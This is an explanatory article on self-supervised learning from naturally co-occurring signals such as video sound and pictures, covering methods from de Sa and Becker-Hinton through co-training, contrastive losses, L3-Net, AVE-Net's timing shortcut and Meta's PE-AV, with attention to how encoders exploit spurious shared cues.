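# Naturally co-occurring signals as supervision, and the shortcuts models find in them

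## How one recorded signal can train a model to read another

Models usually learn to recognise things, such as animals in photographs, through supervised learning. People attach an answer, called a label, to every training example, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. Labels are slow and expensive to make, and for many tasks nobody has made them. Self-supervised learning instead takes the model's prediction target from the data itself. One branch uses signals that occur together, such as the picture and sound in a video, or a photograph on a web page and the caption that often comes with it. These are different modalities, or kinds of data, and a model can learn by predicting one from the other or by matching them. A sound that was recorded for other reasons can therefore take the place of a label in training, and when it does, it is called a natural signal.

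*Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data* (de Sa, 1994) illustrates the idea with a cow. The sight of a cow tends to occur with the sound of mooing, even when nobody provides the label "cow". A system that can process both signals can use the sound as a label for the image, and the image as a label for the sound.

This works because the picture and the sound have a common cause, the animal. Most of what varies in the picture, such as the light or the colour of the hide, has no bearing on the sound. The echo off a barn wall has just as little bearing on the picture. So a model that must guess which sound came with a picture gets no help from the light, and a good deal of help from whether there is a cow. Over many recordings, training strengthens whatever improves the guess, and the model comes to separate cows from other things although nobody has told it that cows exist. (It will not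 learn the name. Someone has to supply that afterwards, which takes far fewer labels.)

A cow is rarely the only thing that a picture and its soundtrack have in common. Wind bends the grass and rumbles in the microphone. One farmer's camera may have both a scratched lens and a faint hum. A model can do well at matching pictures to sounds by using the scratch and the hum instead of the cow.

### Stereo images and vowels

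*A Self-Organizing Neural Network That Discovers Surfaces in Random-Dot Stereograms*, published by Becker and Hinton in 1992, was an early demonstration of this kind of training. Standard neural network training needed an external teacher, which they thought was implausible as an account of how perception develops, so they looked for a replacement. A random-dot stereogram is a pair of images made of scattered dots, one for each eye. Neither image shows a surface on its own. The surface's depth appears only in the disparity, the distance by which the dots shift between the two images. Becker and Hinton gave each small module of their network corresponding patches of the left and right images, gave the neighbouring module the neighbouring patches, and trained the modules to produce outputs that agreed.

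Agreement alone is too easy. If the modules simply minimise the squared difference between their outputs, Becker and Hinton, in *Learning to Make Coherent Predictions in Domains with Discontinuities*, explained, both usually settle on the same constant, whatever the input. What they wanted was outputs that agree closely relative to how much they vary, and their measure was

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{V(d_a + d_b)}{V(d_a - d_b)}$$

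where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the two outputs and $V$ is the variance over the training cases. To make $I$ large, the outputs have to change a lot from case to case and change together. If both outputs are copies of one Gaussian signal with independent Gaussian noise added, $I$ equals the mutual information between that signal and the average of the outputs, that is, the amount that one tells about the other.

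The network learned to extract depth although nothing about a third dimension was built into it. A larger version learned to predict the depth at one spot from the two nearest spots on each side. On cubic surfaces it arrived at weights of −0.147, 0.675, 0.656 and −0.131, compared with optimal weights of −0.167, 0.667, 0.667 and −0.167. This is a striking result for a system without a teacher, but it depended heavily on the stimuli. Disparity was the only property that stayed constant across each stereo image, so the modules' outputs could agree only by representing it. Real-world recordings may have other constant properties that the outputs could represent instead.

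The method in de Sa's 1994 paper carried the idea over to classification. In the simplest case there are two classes of object and two senses, each of which delivers a single number, $x_1$ or $x_2$. Each sense has a boundary, $b_1$ or $b_2$, and assigns an object to a class according to the side on which the number falls. The algorithm moves the boundaries to reduce the disagreement error, the share of objects that the two senses put in different classes:

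$$E(b_1, b_2) = \Pr\{x_1 < b_1,\ x_2 > b_2\} + \Pr\{x_1 > b_1,\ x_2 < b_2\}$$

Each sense learns from the other's output as if it were a label. Many of those outputs are wrong, especially at the start. But if one sense misclassifies A as B about as often as it misclassifies B as A, the errors roughly cancel and the other sense's boundary still ends up near the right place.

The test used recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers, described by two resonant frequencies of the voice. Both "senses" received vowels from this dataset, so the experiment simulated two modalities without using sight. When both sides always received the same vowel, the method classified 76% correctly. Another version gave each vowel on one side a randomly chosen partner vowel on the other, so vowels that sound alike could have partners that are easy to tell apart. Accuracy rose to 79%, compared with 80% for the related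 algorithm trained with labels. Clustering each side separately and then giving the clusters the best possible labels gave 72%. *Category Learning Through Multi-Modality Sensing* (de Sa and Ballard, 1998) later used real sight and sound. Classifiers for a speaker's lip movements and voice trained each other and performed comparably to supervised ones.

### Co-training and the independence assumption

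Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, gave a precise condition for when such mutual teaching should succeed. Their task was to find course home pages among 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments. Each page has two views: the words on the page and the words in links to it from elsewhere. Blum and Mitchell trained one classifier on each view, starting from only 12 labelled pages. From a pool of unlabelled pages, each classifier then picked the one it most confidently classified as a course page and the three it most confidently classified as something else. Blum and Mitchell added these pages to the training set with the classifier's labels and retrained both classifiers. They ran this cycle 30 times.

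The error of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. Always answering "not a course page" gives an error of 22%. The classifier that used the page improved more, from 12.9% to 6.2%. The one that used the links improved only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. The results came from one dataset and five random splits, and Blum and Mitchell called them preliminary.

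Their theory rests on two conditions. Either view must be enough, in principle, to determine the class. And given the true class, the two views must be independent. Write $x_1$ for the words on the page, $x_2$ for the words in the links and $c$ for the class. The second condition is then

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid c) = P(x_1 \mid c)\,P(x_2 \mid c)$$

Once a page is known to be a course page, its wording does not help predict the wording of the links.

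Suppose the page classifier starts with a crude rule, such as treating every page with the word "handouts" as a course page. The rule is often wrong, but under independence its errors are unrelated to the link words once the class is known. The link classifier therefore receives correct answers mixed with random noise, which averages out with enough data. Blum and Mitchell proved that under this condition unlabelled data alone can improve any initial rule that is somewhat better than chance to arbitrarily high accuracy, provided that the right classifier is learnable from noisy labels. At the other extreme, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical, the second view may add nothing. Independence is a reasonable starting assumption because different people usually write a page and the links to it, but Blum and Mitchell took the strength of their theorem as a sign that the assumption was "not really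 so plausible after all".

A nuisance shared by both views breaks it. Let $z$ be something irrelevant to the class that leaves a trace in both, such as the name of the university. Each view now consists of a useful part and the nuisance: $x_1 = (s_1, z)$ and $x_2 = (s_2, z)$. Even when the class is known, seeing $z$ in the links reveals what $z$ is on the page, so

$$P(x_1 \mid x_2, c) \neq P(x_1 \mid c)$$

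and the errors of one classifier need no longer look random to the other. If the crude rule happens to favour pages from one university, the link classifier can learn to recognise that university.

A method that uses no labels can produce classifiers that do no better than chance. Suppose two classes are equally common, and the useful part of each view gives the right class 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two classifiers that rely on the useful parts, one for each view, will disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Now suppose both views also reveal $z$, which takes two values equally often and is unrelated to the class. Two classifiers that output $z$ never disagree, so training that minimises disagreement favours them, even though each is right about the class only half the time.

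De Sa's *Sensory Modality Segregation* reports a similar result with real speech. One speaker repeated five syllables (ba, va, da, ga and wa) in front of a camera and a microphone. The experiment split the sound features and the lip features into two parts each, then divided the parts between the two sides of the network in every combination. One part of the sound features gave 89% accuracy by itself when trained with labels. Yet placing it with the lip features, opposite the rest of the sound, made that side perform worse than leaving it out. Moving features to the wrong side hurt performance in all but one of the divisions compared. Nearby frequencies in a sound rise and fall together even within a single syllable, so the two sides could agree by tracking those frequencies without distinguishing the syllables. Co-training suffers less from such links because its few labels keep tying the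 classifiers to the classes, whereas the disagreement method uses only the joint pattern of the two signals.

### The contrastive loss

Later systems mostly compare embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks called encoders produce from their inputs. One encoder handles pictures and another handles sounds, and they are trained to give a picture and its own sound similar embeddings. Their pretext task, a task used only to make the model learn something useful, is to pick a given picture's sound out of a batch. A positive pair is a picture and a sound that occurred together, and a negative pair is a picture and a sound from different recordings. Negative pairs counter the collapse that Becker and Hinton ran into, because encoders that give every input the same embedding cannot pick out the right sound.

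A contrastive loss is a training objective that pulls the embeddings of positive pairs together and pushes those of negative pairs apart. The most common version is InfoNCE, which Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy*, describe as the default in their survey of multimodal learning. In the notation of *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), for a batch of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, it is

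$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th picture and $y_j$ the $j$-th sound. The encoders $f$ and $g$ turn them into the embeddings $f(x_i)$ and $g(y_j)$, and $a_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of these embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The pair is positive when $j = i$ and negative when $j \neq i$. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. At $\tau = 0.1$, a gap of 1 in similarity becomes a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the true partner. Its negative logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. In practice, training averages this loss with the matching loss from sounds to pictures.

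*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states that, in general, minimising this loss encourages encoders to preserve what the two views share and discard what is peculiar to one. Wen and colleagues are more cautious about the discarding. A detail found in only one modality does not help with matching, they note, but nothing in the loss forces the encoder to drop it. On the preservation of shared information, *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) summarises proofs that, under suitable assumptions about how the data arise, contrastive learning isolates the shared factors as a block without identifying the individual factors inside it. In the farm videos, that block contains the cow, but also the wind and the scratch that goes with the hum.

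### A cue worth half the loss

If a batch holds 256 pairs of pictures and sounds, the model must find each picture's true partner among 256 sounds. A model that has learned nothing gives each sound a probability of 1/256, so its loss is ln 256, or about 5.55. This is the baseline for measuring how much a meaningless cue can lower the loss.

Suppose every recording carries a cue, such as a mark left by one of 16 recording devices, that is present in both picture and sound and unrelated to the content. Each of its 16 values is equally likely. An encoder can give each value its own direction and ignore everything else. The true partner always has the matching value, and each of the other 255 candidates has it with probability 1/16, so on average the cue leaves about 17 candidates that the model cannot tell apart. At a temperature of 0.1, the other 239 add almost nothing to the loss, which is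 about ln 17, or 2.8. This is about half the loss from guessing at random among all 256 candidates (ln 256, or 5.5), although the model still cannot tell a cow from a tractor.

InfoNCE also gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the two signals, equal to ln $N$ minus the loss. In this example the bound is about 2.75, just under the ln 16 ≈ 2.77 that the cue carries. The bound is a sound measure of shared information, but the information shared here is about recording devices.

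In a larger batch, the same cue removes a smaller share of the loss. With 65,536 candidates, guessing gives a loss of 11.1 and the cue lowers it by only about 2.8, so more remains for other features to reduce. A cue with more values removes more of the loss. In a batch of 256, a cue with 256 values would leave about two candidates and bring the loss down to roughly 0.6. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) added a different watermark to the corner of every image in a standard set of small photographs. Each positive pair consisted of two altered copies of the same image, both with its watermark. The contrastive loss quickly fell to zero, whereas without the watermarks it fell much more slowly.

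After gaining the easy 2.8 reduction in loss, a model may sometimes go on to learn about cows to reduce the rest. But Chen (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets with competing features and found that a few bits of easily learned shared information can suppress the learning of other features, or prevent it entirely. Sixteen equally likely values amount to four bits. Even reaching the lowest possible loss doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a particular feature. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that, in the limit of many negatives, the minimum can be reached both by an encoder that distinguishes any given feature and by one that ignores it.

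Training with negative pairs can still fail when nuisances are correlated across modalities. *When to Align, When to Predict* (2026) reports a simulation that gradually increased the correlation between a nuisance in one modality and a nuisance in the other. Regression from one modality to the other failed at a correlation of about 0.14, while a contrastive encoder failed at about 0.88. Negative pairs reduce the weight of whatever is common to the whole batch. A nuisance that is shared within a matched pair but differs between pairs behaves just like the signal, so the loss cannot separate them.

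### Proxies, goals and shortcuts

The goal is what the trainer wants, in this example a model that recognises what is in the picture. The proxy is the measurable quantity that training optimises in its place. Here the proxy is success at matching, which the loss measures. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, it is the reward, a number the model learns to increase. A shortcut is a cue that helps the model do well on the proxy but does not serve the goal.

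The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images of the same kind, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, its performance dropped to guessing, because it had learned positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit the training data, so the network could not have learned from it that shape was what mattered. Similarly, a classifier trained on photographs of cows in pastures may fail on a cow on a beach because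 it relied on the grass. Geirhos and colleagues also describe shortcut learning in animals, with rats that appeared to distinguish subtle colours on the walls of a maze but were in fact smelling the paint.

The link between cows and grass is a spurious correlation, a statistical link that holds in the training data but fails in other conditions. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. The usual test in machine learning deliberately avoids such a shift by holding out a random part of the dataset. That part contains the same cues in the same proportions, so the test cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. Self-supervised training makes shortcuts harder to notice. If every camera leaves its own trace in both picture and sound, a model may use that trace to match the two correctly even in new recordings.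 The failure appears only when someone uses the embeddings for another task.

Many tests of detectors report an AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random example that contains the thing it is meant to detect than to a random example that doesn't. Suppose a detector scores three recordings with a cow and two without. There are six ways to pair a recording with a cow and one without. If the recording with the cow scores higher in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A cow detector with an AUC of 95% on the farm where it was trained and 55% on the next farm has probably learned to rely on features specific to the first farm.

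Neither a low loss nor a high score on data similar to the training data can show what a model has learned from a natural signal. What it learned depends on how the recordings were produced. The same two questions apply to a soundtrack, a caption, a doctor's report or a user's reaction: what was the signal meant to represent, and what other information did it carry?

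## Sound and picture in video

Any camera with a microphone records images and sound together. By 2016, websites such as Flickr and YouTube held millions of these recordings, and researchers began to use them to train much larger networks than de Sa's. The early methods differed mainly in what information they took from one signal to train a network on the other.

### Clusters and teachers

Owens, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Sight from Sound*, trained a network to predict from a single video frame what the scene sounded like. The exact sound can't be predicted from one frame, since a picture of a crowd makes speech likely but doesn't show which syllable someone is saying. So they averaged 3.75 seconds of audio into 502 numbers that describe its texture, such as how loud each frequency band is and which bands rise and fall together. They then sorted these summaries into 30 clusters.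 One contained many water scenes with loud wind, and another contained the noise of many people talking at once. They trained the network to predict each frame's cluster, using 1.8 million frames from 360,000 Flickr videos.

The network never became good at predicting the sound cluster. On new videos it chose the right one 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% for guessing and 6.6% for always choosing the most common cluster. Prediction was only a pretext task, though, and Owens and colleagues cared more about what the network had learned from it. They took the 256 units in its last convolutional layer and showed people the 60 images to which each unit responded most strongly. For 91 units, at least 60% of these images contained the same kind of object in the area that activated the unit. A network trained on human scene labels had 117 such units. The soundtrack affected which objects the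 units detected. Of the 91 units, 49 responded to things with a characteristic sound, such as babies and waterfalls, compared with 26 of the 117.

Still, Owens and colleagues could hear the object in only 43.7% of the videos behind these 49 units. They excluded fireworks from the count because the soundtracks of those videos were mostly wind or voices. A unit that detects fireworks may be useful, but the sound of fireworks had little to do with how it arose.

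In *Self-Supervised Learning by Cross-Modal Audio-Video Clustering*, Alwassel, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) replaced the hand-designed summary with clusters from each modality, which served as training labels for the other. Their method, XDC, starts with a video encoder and an audio encoder with random weights. It clusters the audio embeddings and trains the video encoder to predict each clip's audio cluster, while the audio encoder learns to predict the video clusters. Then it clusters the improved embeddings and repeats, for five or six rounds. The two modalities produced different groupings, with scuba diving grouped with snorkelling by sound and with feeding fish by sight.

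Alwassel and colleagues then fine-tuned the video encoder with labels on UCF101, a test of recognising human actions. The encoder, which had first been trained on 240,000 videos from the Kinetics dataset, reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for an encoder trained on its own clusters. Two video encoders that swapped clusters reached 61.3%, so the benefit came from sound and not from the swapping.

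With 65 million videos and longer clips, XDC reached 95.5% accuracy at action recognition, compared with 94.2% for the same network trained on the human labels of Kinetics. It was the first self-supervised method to beat large-scale supervised training at this task, but it needed about 270 times as many videos. On the 240,000 Kinetics videos alone, it reached 86.8%. People's choices also helped a little, because the 65 million videos came from a search for tags related to the Kinetics actions. With 65 million random videos, XDC still reached 94.6%.

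*SoundNet* (Aytar, Vondrick and Torralba, 2016) used the pictures in two million Flickr videos to train an audio network. Two vision networks, already trained on labelled photographs of objects and scenes, assigned category probabilities to the video frames, and the audio network learned to output the same probabilities from the soundtrack alone. Aytar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the audio network's internal features, using a small set of labelled sounds. On ESC-50, a benchmark of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes such as dog barks and door knocks, the classifier reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier system and 81.3% for untrained human listeners. A network of the same depth trained only on the labelled sounds reached 51.1%.

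SoundNet learned from two million unlabelled soundtracks, but it still depended on human labels indirectly, because the vision networks had learned their categories from them. It used the pairing of picture and sound in each video to transfer those categories to sound.

### L3-Net and the matching task

*Look, Listen and Learn* (Arandjelović and Zisserman, 2017) removed the trained teacher and started all of the network's weights at random. The network, L3-Net, takes one video frame and one second of audio and predicts whether they belong together. The audio is converted to a spectrogram, an image with time on one axis and frequency on the other, so that two subnetworks of nearly identical design can process the picture and the sound. Each subnetwork turns its input into 512 numbers. L3-Net joins the two lists and passes them through two more layers, which output "match" or "no match".

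A positive pair is a random frame from a random video and a random second of that video's audio that overlaps the frame. A negative pair is a random frame from one video and a random second of audio from another. Positive and negative pairs are equally common. Training L3-Net on 60 million pairs from 400,000 ten-second Flickr clips took two days on 16 GPUs.

L3-Net answered correctly for 78% of new pairs, where guessing gives 50%. In informal tests, people did only a few percent better, because a single frame and one second of sound are often not enough to tell whether the two belong together. On a second set of videos, which had action labels, L3-Net scored 74%. A version whose subnetworks had first learned from those labels also scored 74%.

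As with Owens and colleagues, the main test was whether the features were useful for other tasks. On ESC-50, a simple classifier on L3-Net's audio features reached 79.3%, about five points above SoundNet and two below the human listeners. The same network with random, untrained weights reached 62.5%, so training on the matching task added about 17 points. On DCASE, a benchmark of ten kinds of places such as parks and buses, L3-Net reached 93%, compared with 88% for SoundNet and 85% for the untrained network. L3-Net's visual features did less well, roughly matching the self-supervised methods of the day that used only images. A linear classifier on these features assigned 32.3% of photographs to the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

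Arandjelović and Zisserman described the task as a form of co-training, with sight and sound as the two views, but without the few labelled examples that Blum and Mitchell started from. They also argued that a network could solve the task only by learning to detect meaningful things in both views, but their next network showed that this was wrong.

### The 0.04-second shortcut

L3-Net could judge whether a picture and a sound matched, but it could not search for one given the other, because it combined their features only in its final layers and nothing made those features directly comparable. Arandjelović and Zisserman (2017), in *Objects that Sound*, built AVE-Net to find sounds that could go with a given picture, and vice versa. It turns each input into an embedding of 128 numbers and uses only the distance between the two embeddings to decide whether the inputs match. They trained it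 on about 263,000 clips of musical instruments, singing and tools from AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube videos. They used AudioSet's sound labels only to evaluate the search results.

In the first version of the training program, a positive pair consisted of a random frame and one second of audio centred on it. The videos had 25 frames per second, so the middle of every positive audio clip fell on a multiple of 0.04 seconds. The audio in a negative pair was a random one-second clip from another video, and its middle could fall anywhere, for example at 3.1737 seconds.

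The difference is inaudible, but the network apparently learned to detect it. Arandjelović and Zisserman suspected that it picked up faint traces of MPEG compression or of resampling, the conversion of audio to a different number of measurements per second. AVE-Net judged 87.6% of pairs correctly with the flaw and 81.9% without it, so the flaw removed nearly a third of the errors. A network that could read the timing perfectly could in principle have avoided almost all of them while hardly needing to look at the picture. Audio at 48,000 measurements per second has 1,920 possible positions in every 0.04 seconds, and a random clip lands on the right one about once in 1,920 times.

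In the farm example, the scratched lens and the hum helped because they occurred in both modalities. This shortcut is in the audio alone. It came from the rule for building negative pairs rather than the recording, because that rule made wrong answers differ from right ones. The contrastive loss avoids this shortcut when the negatives come from the same batch. Each sound is then the right answer for its own picture and a wrong answer for all the others, so a property of the sound alone cannot reveal whether a pair is correct.

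The flawed network did clearly better on the proxy task. Testing it on new videos would not reveal the problem if the same program built the test pairs. But when Arandjelović and Zisserman used the embeddings for search, the flawed network was consistently 1 to 2% worse. Unlike matching accuracy, search quality can't be measured without labels, because someone has to know that a retrieved clip really contains a violin. The network had learned mostly what it was supposed to learn and used the timing as well, so the loss was small and the flaw was harder to notice than a complete failure would have been.

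The fix was to start the negative audio at multiples of 0.04 seconds too, so that timing no longer distinguished positive pairs from negative ones. L3-Net never had this problem, because its positive clips only had to overlap the frame and could start anywhere, as the negative clips could. Arandjelović and Zisserman had chosen this rule to get more training examples from each video, and it happened to prevent the shortcut.

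They compared this to an earlier case in which networks used the colour fringes left by a lens to locate patches within a photograph. They also warned that random shifts would not suit every task, since some need sound and picture to be exactly aligned.

Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse in Space and Time*, trained a network to synchronise sound and picture by estimating how early or late the soundtrack is, in steps of 0.2 seconds. They found that compression can reveal how far into a video a clip begins. By default, the standard conversion software for MPEG-4 Part 2, a common video format, stores a complete frame every 12 frames and only the changes in between, which leaves a regularly repeating pattern in the image. AAC, a common audio format, also reveals timing, for reasons they could not identify. A network that can read the time from both sound and picture can subtract one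 from the other to get the offset, without recognising any events in the clip.

Iashin and colleagues test for this by cutting a random piece out of a ten-second clip and training a small network to predict which of 50 possible starting times it came from. Nothing in the content should make this possible, so accuracy well above chance, which is 2%, indicates a leak. The network's accuracy was far above 2% on video in the MPEG-4 Part 2 format. They recommend H.264, a newer format that places its complete frames less regularly, and audio sampled 16,000 times per second. These choices reduce the leak. Uncompressed recordings would be safer still, but YouTube compresses everything it stores.

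AVE-Net also showed that a real connection between sound and picture can be unhelpful. Arandjelović and Zisserman gave one version of the network 25 frames instead of one, and another a single frame plus optical flow, a map of how each part of the image is moving. Matching accuracy rose from 81.9% to 84.7% and 84.9% respectively, but search did not improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the version with optical flow scored 0.558 when searching for sounds with a picture and 0.588 when searching for pictures with a sound, compared with 0.561 and 0.587 for the single-frame network. The network may have matched changes in movement to changes in sound, such as a guitarist's fingers to the notes, and so had less need to learn what a guitar is. That link would hold in any new recording, but it did not help with search.

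### PE-AV and its machine-written captions

Newer models have replaced these systems. On 16 December 2025, Meta released Perception Encoder Audiovisual (PE-AV). *Introducing SAM Audio* (2025) describes it as the engine of a new system for separating sounds in a recording. In a setting that excluded the benchmarks' training data, PE-AV scored 94.7% on ESC-50, compared with 79.3% for L3-Net using a classifier trained on ESC-50's labels.

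PE-AV has encoders for audio, video and text, and another that combines audio and video. Vyas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning*, trained it on ten kinds of pairs. Each clip has three captions: one for what can be heard, one for what can be seen, and one for both. The first training stage uses eight pairings:

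- audio with the video, the audio caption and the joint caption
- video with each of the three captions
- the combined audio and video with the audio caption and the joint caption

The second stage adds two pairings, one matching audio plus the video caption with the video, and the other matching video plus the audio caption with the audio. The loss treats every combination in a batch as a separate yes-or-no classification of whether the two items belong together, much as L3-Net's task did. Audio with video is the only one of the ten pairings that contains no text.

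Models generated most of the text, because few videos have a caption that describes their sound. Vyas and colleagues first ran two weak audio captioning models and a stronger video captioning model on about 100 million clips. Another model scored how well each audio caption fitted the sound. For a video of a steam train, one audio caption described a train and its whistle and scored 0.50, while the other described someone using a wrench on a typewriter and scored −0.08. A language model, Llama 3.1, then merged the captions, taking the scores into account. Vyas and colleagues trained an early PE-AV on the merged captions, connected it to a language model to write better captions, and trained the final PE-AV on those.

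The table compares these results with the best earlier ones that Vyas and colleagues list. Retrieval scores are the share of searches that returned the right item first.

| Benchmark | Task | Earlier best | PE-AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps | finding a sound from a description | 35.4% | 45.8% |
| VGGSound | classifying sounds | 36.0% | 47.1% |
| ActivityNet | finding a video from a description | 60.4% | 66.5% |
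| Kinetics-400 | classifying actions | 76.9% | 78.9% |

The AudioCaps result is slightly higher because the training data included data from the benchmarks. Without that data it is 43.4%, still well ahead. A somewhat less favorable outside comparison comes from *MVEB* (El Assadi, Solomatin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 33 models on video tasks and ranked the large PE-AV joint sixth among the 16 that could run the full benchmark. It scored 62.0 on retrieval, close to the best score of 62.3. Models built on large multimodal language models led in most of the other categories.

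PE-AV is good at identifying what makes a sound but apparently poor at identifying when it happens. *FATE* (2026), a work on matching individual moments, reports that PE-AV ranked the right moment first in 5 to 7% of cases when given about 17 candidates from the same video, where guessing would give about 6%. With about 850 candidates from 50 videos, it succeeded in 2 to 5% of cases, far more than the 0.1% expected from guessing, so it often finds the right video but can't reliably locate the moment within it. This fits its training, in which the wrong answers in a batch come from other clips, and a model can reject those without using any information about timing.

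### What the generated text adds

Vyas and colleagues compared real and synthetic captions by training smaller models on the same number of examples. The model trained only on synthetic captions averaged 43.0 across nine benchmarks, and the one trained only on real captions averaged 14.9. This gap overstates the advantage of synthetic captions, because the real captions in this experiment described only audio, and the model trained on them scored close to zero on all four video tests. On tests that both models could do, the gap was smaller but mostly still large. The scores were 26.1 against 16.4 for finding a sound from a description, though only 60.7 against 58.4 for recognising musical genres. The best mixture, with ten synthetic captions for each real one, averaged 45.4.

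The effect of adding pairings should be interpreted with the same caution. Training on all eight pairings instead of one (audio with its caption) raised the average score from 19.0 to 43.2, but most of the gain came from tests that the one-pairing model was not trained for. The score for finding sounds from descriptions, which that model was trained to do, rose only from 31.9 to 32.9.

PE-AV learns the names of things from text, because sound and picture alone cannot supply them. Captioning models can write this text for 100 million clips because they learned from captions written by people. PE-AV resembles SoundNet more than L3-Net in that it takes in human judgement through an earlier model, along with that model's mistakes.

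The captions also weaken the independence between the two views that Blum and Mitchell's theorem relied on. In one example from Vyas and colleagues, a man at a table unwraps and eats sweets. One audio model labelled the sounds as speech and crumpling, the other as speech and chewing. The final audio caption has him "eating candies", which only the video caption mentioned. Here the picture correctly resolved an ambiguous sound. But if the video model had mistaken the sweets for grapes, the same error could have appeared in the audio, video and joint captions. Training would then have rewarded PE-AV for reproducing the error, and comparing the captions would not have revealed it.

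In a blind comparison on about 50 clips, people judged the merged audio captions better than one original model's captions 65% of the time and worse 6.5% of the time. This is reassuring about the average caption, but the sample is very small for judging errors across 100 million clips.

### Pairs that do not match

The sound and picture in a video don't always match. A camera operator talks over the scene, an editor adds music, or a dog barks out of view. Arandjelović and Zisserman listed such cases in 2017, and their L3-Net learned in spite of them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) still found, in *Semantic Noise Reduction via Teacher-Guided Dual-Path Audio-Visual Representation Learning*, that sound and picture were loosely related or mismatched in a considerable portion of AudioSet's clips. The dataset's makers had collected the clips for classifying sounds, which doesn't depend on what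 the camera was pointing at.

Wang and colleagues worked on mismatches within a clip. Many recent systems train one network both to fill in hidden patches of the image and spectrogram and to match sound to picture. Filling in patches works best with most of the input hidden, typically 75%. The rest may be a silent stretch of audio and an empty patch of wall, which the network is then trained to match as a positive pair. Wang and colleagues ran the two tasks separately and hid only 50% of the input for matching. A second copy of the network, which saw the whole input, helped choose the patches to keep. On AudioSet, searches by sound ranked the right video first 37.1% of the time, up from 27.9%. Searches by video ranked the right sound first 37.4% of the time, up from 35.2%. The method still treats a clip with completely unrelated music as a full positive pair.

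Emara, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Pairs Align*, changed how much each pair counts. They used 100,000 clips with machine-written captions, separate ones for sound and picture. A language model compared the captions and scored their agreement from 0 to 1. A man swinging a golf club, with a male voice speaking, got 0.23. The score then serves as a weight $w_i$ in the contrastive loss:

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i} w_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \ln\frac{\exp(a_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(a_{ij}/\tau)}$$

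If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary loss. With a weight of 0.23, the golf clip has less than a quarter of the usual influence on which embeddings the encoders pull together. Training uses equal weights for the first two passes through the data, then lowers the weights of the worst pairs, and later those of the others. Earlier methods computed the weights from the similarity of the model's own embeddings. Emara and colleagues objected that these similarities are an unreliable guide to which pairs match, because the model has already learned to treat every pair as a match.

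Emara and colleagues measured the result by adding up six retrieval percentages, for a maximum of 600. The weights raised this sum from 211.5 to 224.1. When the researchers deliberately gave 15% of the training clips the wrong soundtrack, the sum fell to 180.7 with the ordinary method and 195.2 with the weighted one. Discarding poorly matched pairs altogether lowered the sum to 160.4 when the cutoff score was 0.4, and to 69.2 when it was 0.7. Some of that loss may come from having less data, but it suggests that a partly matching pair, such as a walk in a park with a dog barking off camera, is still useful for training.

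This method also relies on generated text, here to judge the natural pairs, but its judgments are better checked. People rated how well sound and picture matched in 200 clips, and the language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.957. The two sets of scores differed by more than 0.2 in only 11 clips.

The ordinary method kept a small advantage on the test clips whose sound and picture had least in common. The test counts a soundtrack as correct if it came from the same video, even when it is a voice unrelated to the golf on screen. A model that has learned to connect golf courses with such talk therefore gets credit for it. Like the training signal, the test is based on the assumption that whatever occurs together belongs together, so a higher score on these clips need not mean a better model.

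Human labels do not avoid this difficulty entirely. El Assadi and colleagues tested models on the same video tasks with and without the soundtrack. Sound helped when the labelers had used both sound and picture, and hurt when they had used only the picture. The difference was about six points and held across model families.

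## Patches of one photograph and the traces of the camera

Signals that occur together can also come from a single modality. A camera records all parts of a photograph at the same moment, and their arrangement depends on what was in front of the lens. For example, a cow's head is usually higher than its hooves. A model trained to predict where one part of a photograph lies relative to another may therefore have to learn what cows look like, and the correct relative position is known from the photograph itself.

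### Predicting the position of a patch

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, turned this into a pretext task. They used the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet without their labels. From each photograph they cut a random 96-by-96-pixel patch and a second patch from one of the eight positions around it, such as directly above or to the lower right. The network receives only the two patches and predicts which position the second one came from. It processes each patch separately, with the same weights, and combines the results only in its last layers, so most of what it learns has to describe a single patch.

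An alternative was to replace one patch with a patch from another photograph and train the network to detect the replacement. Doersch and colleagues rejected this because differences in lighting and colour would reveal the answer. Two patches from the same photograph share their lighting, so the network can't use lighting to tell right answers from wrong ones.

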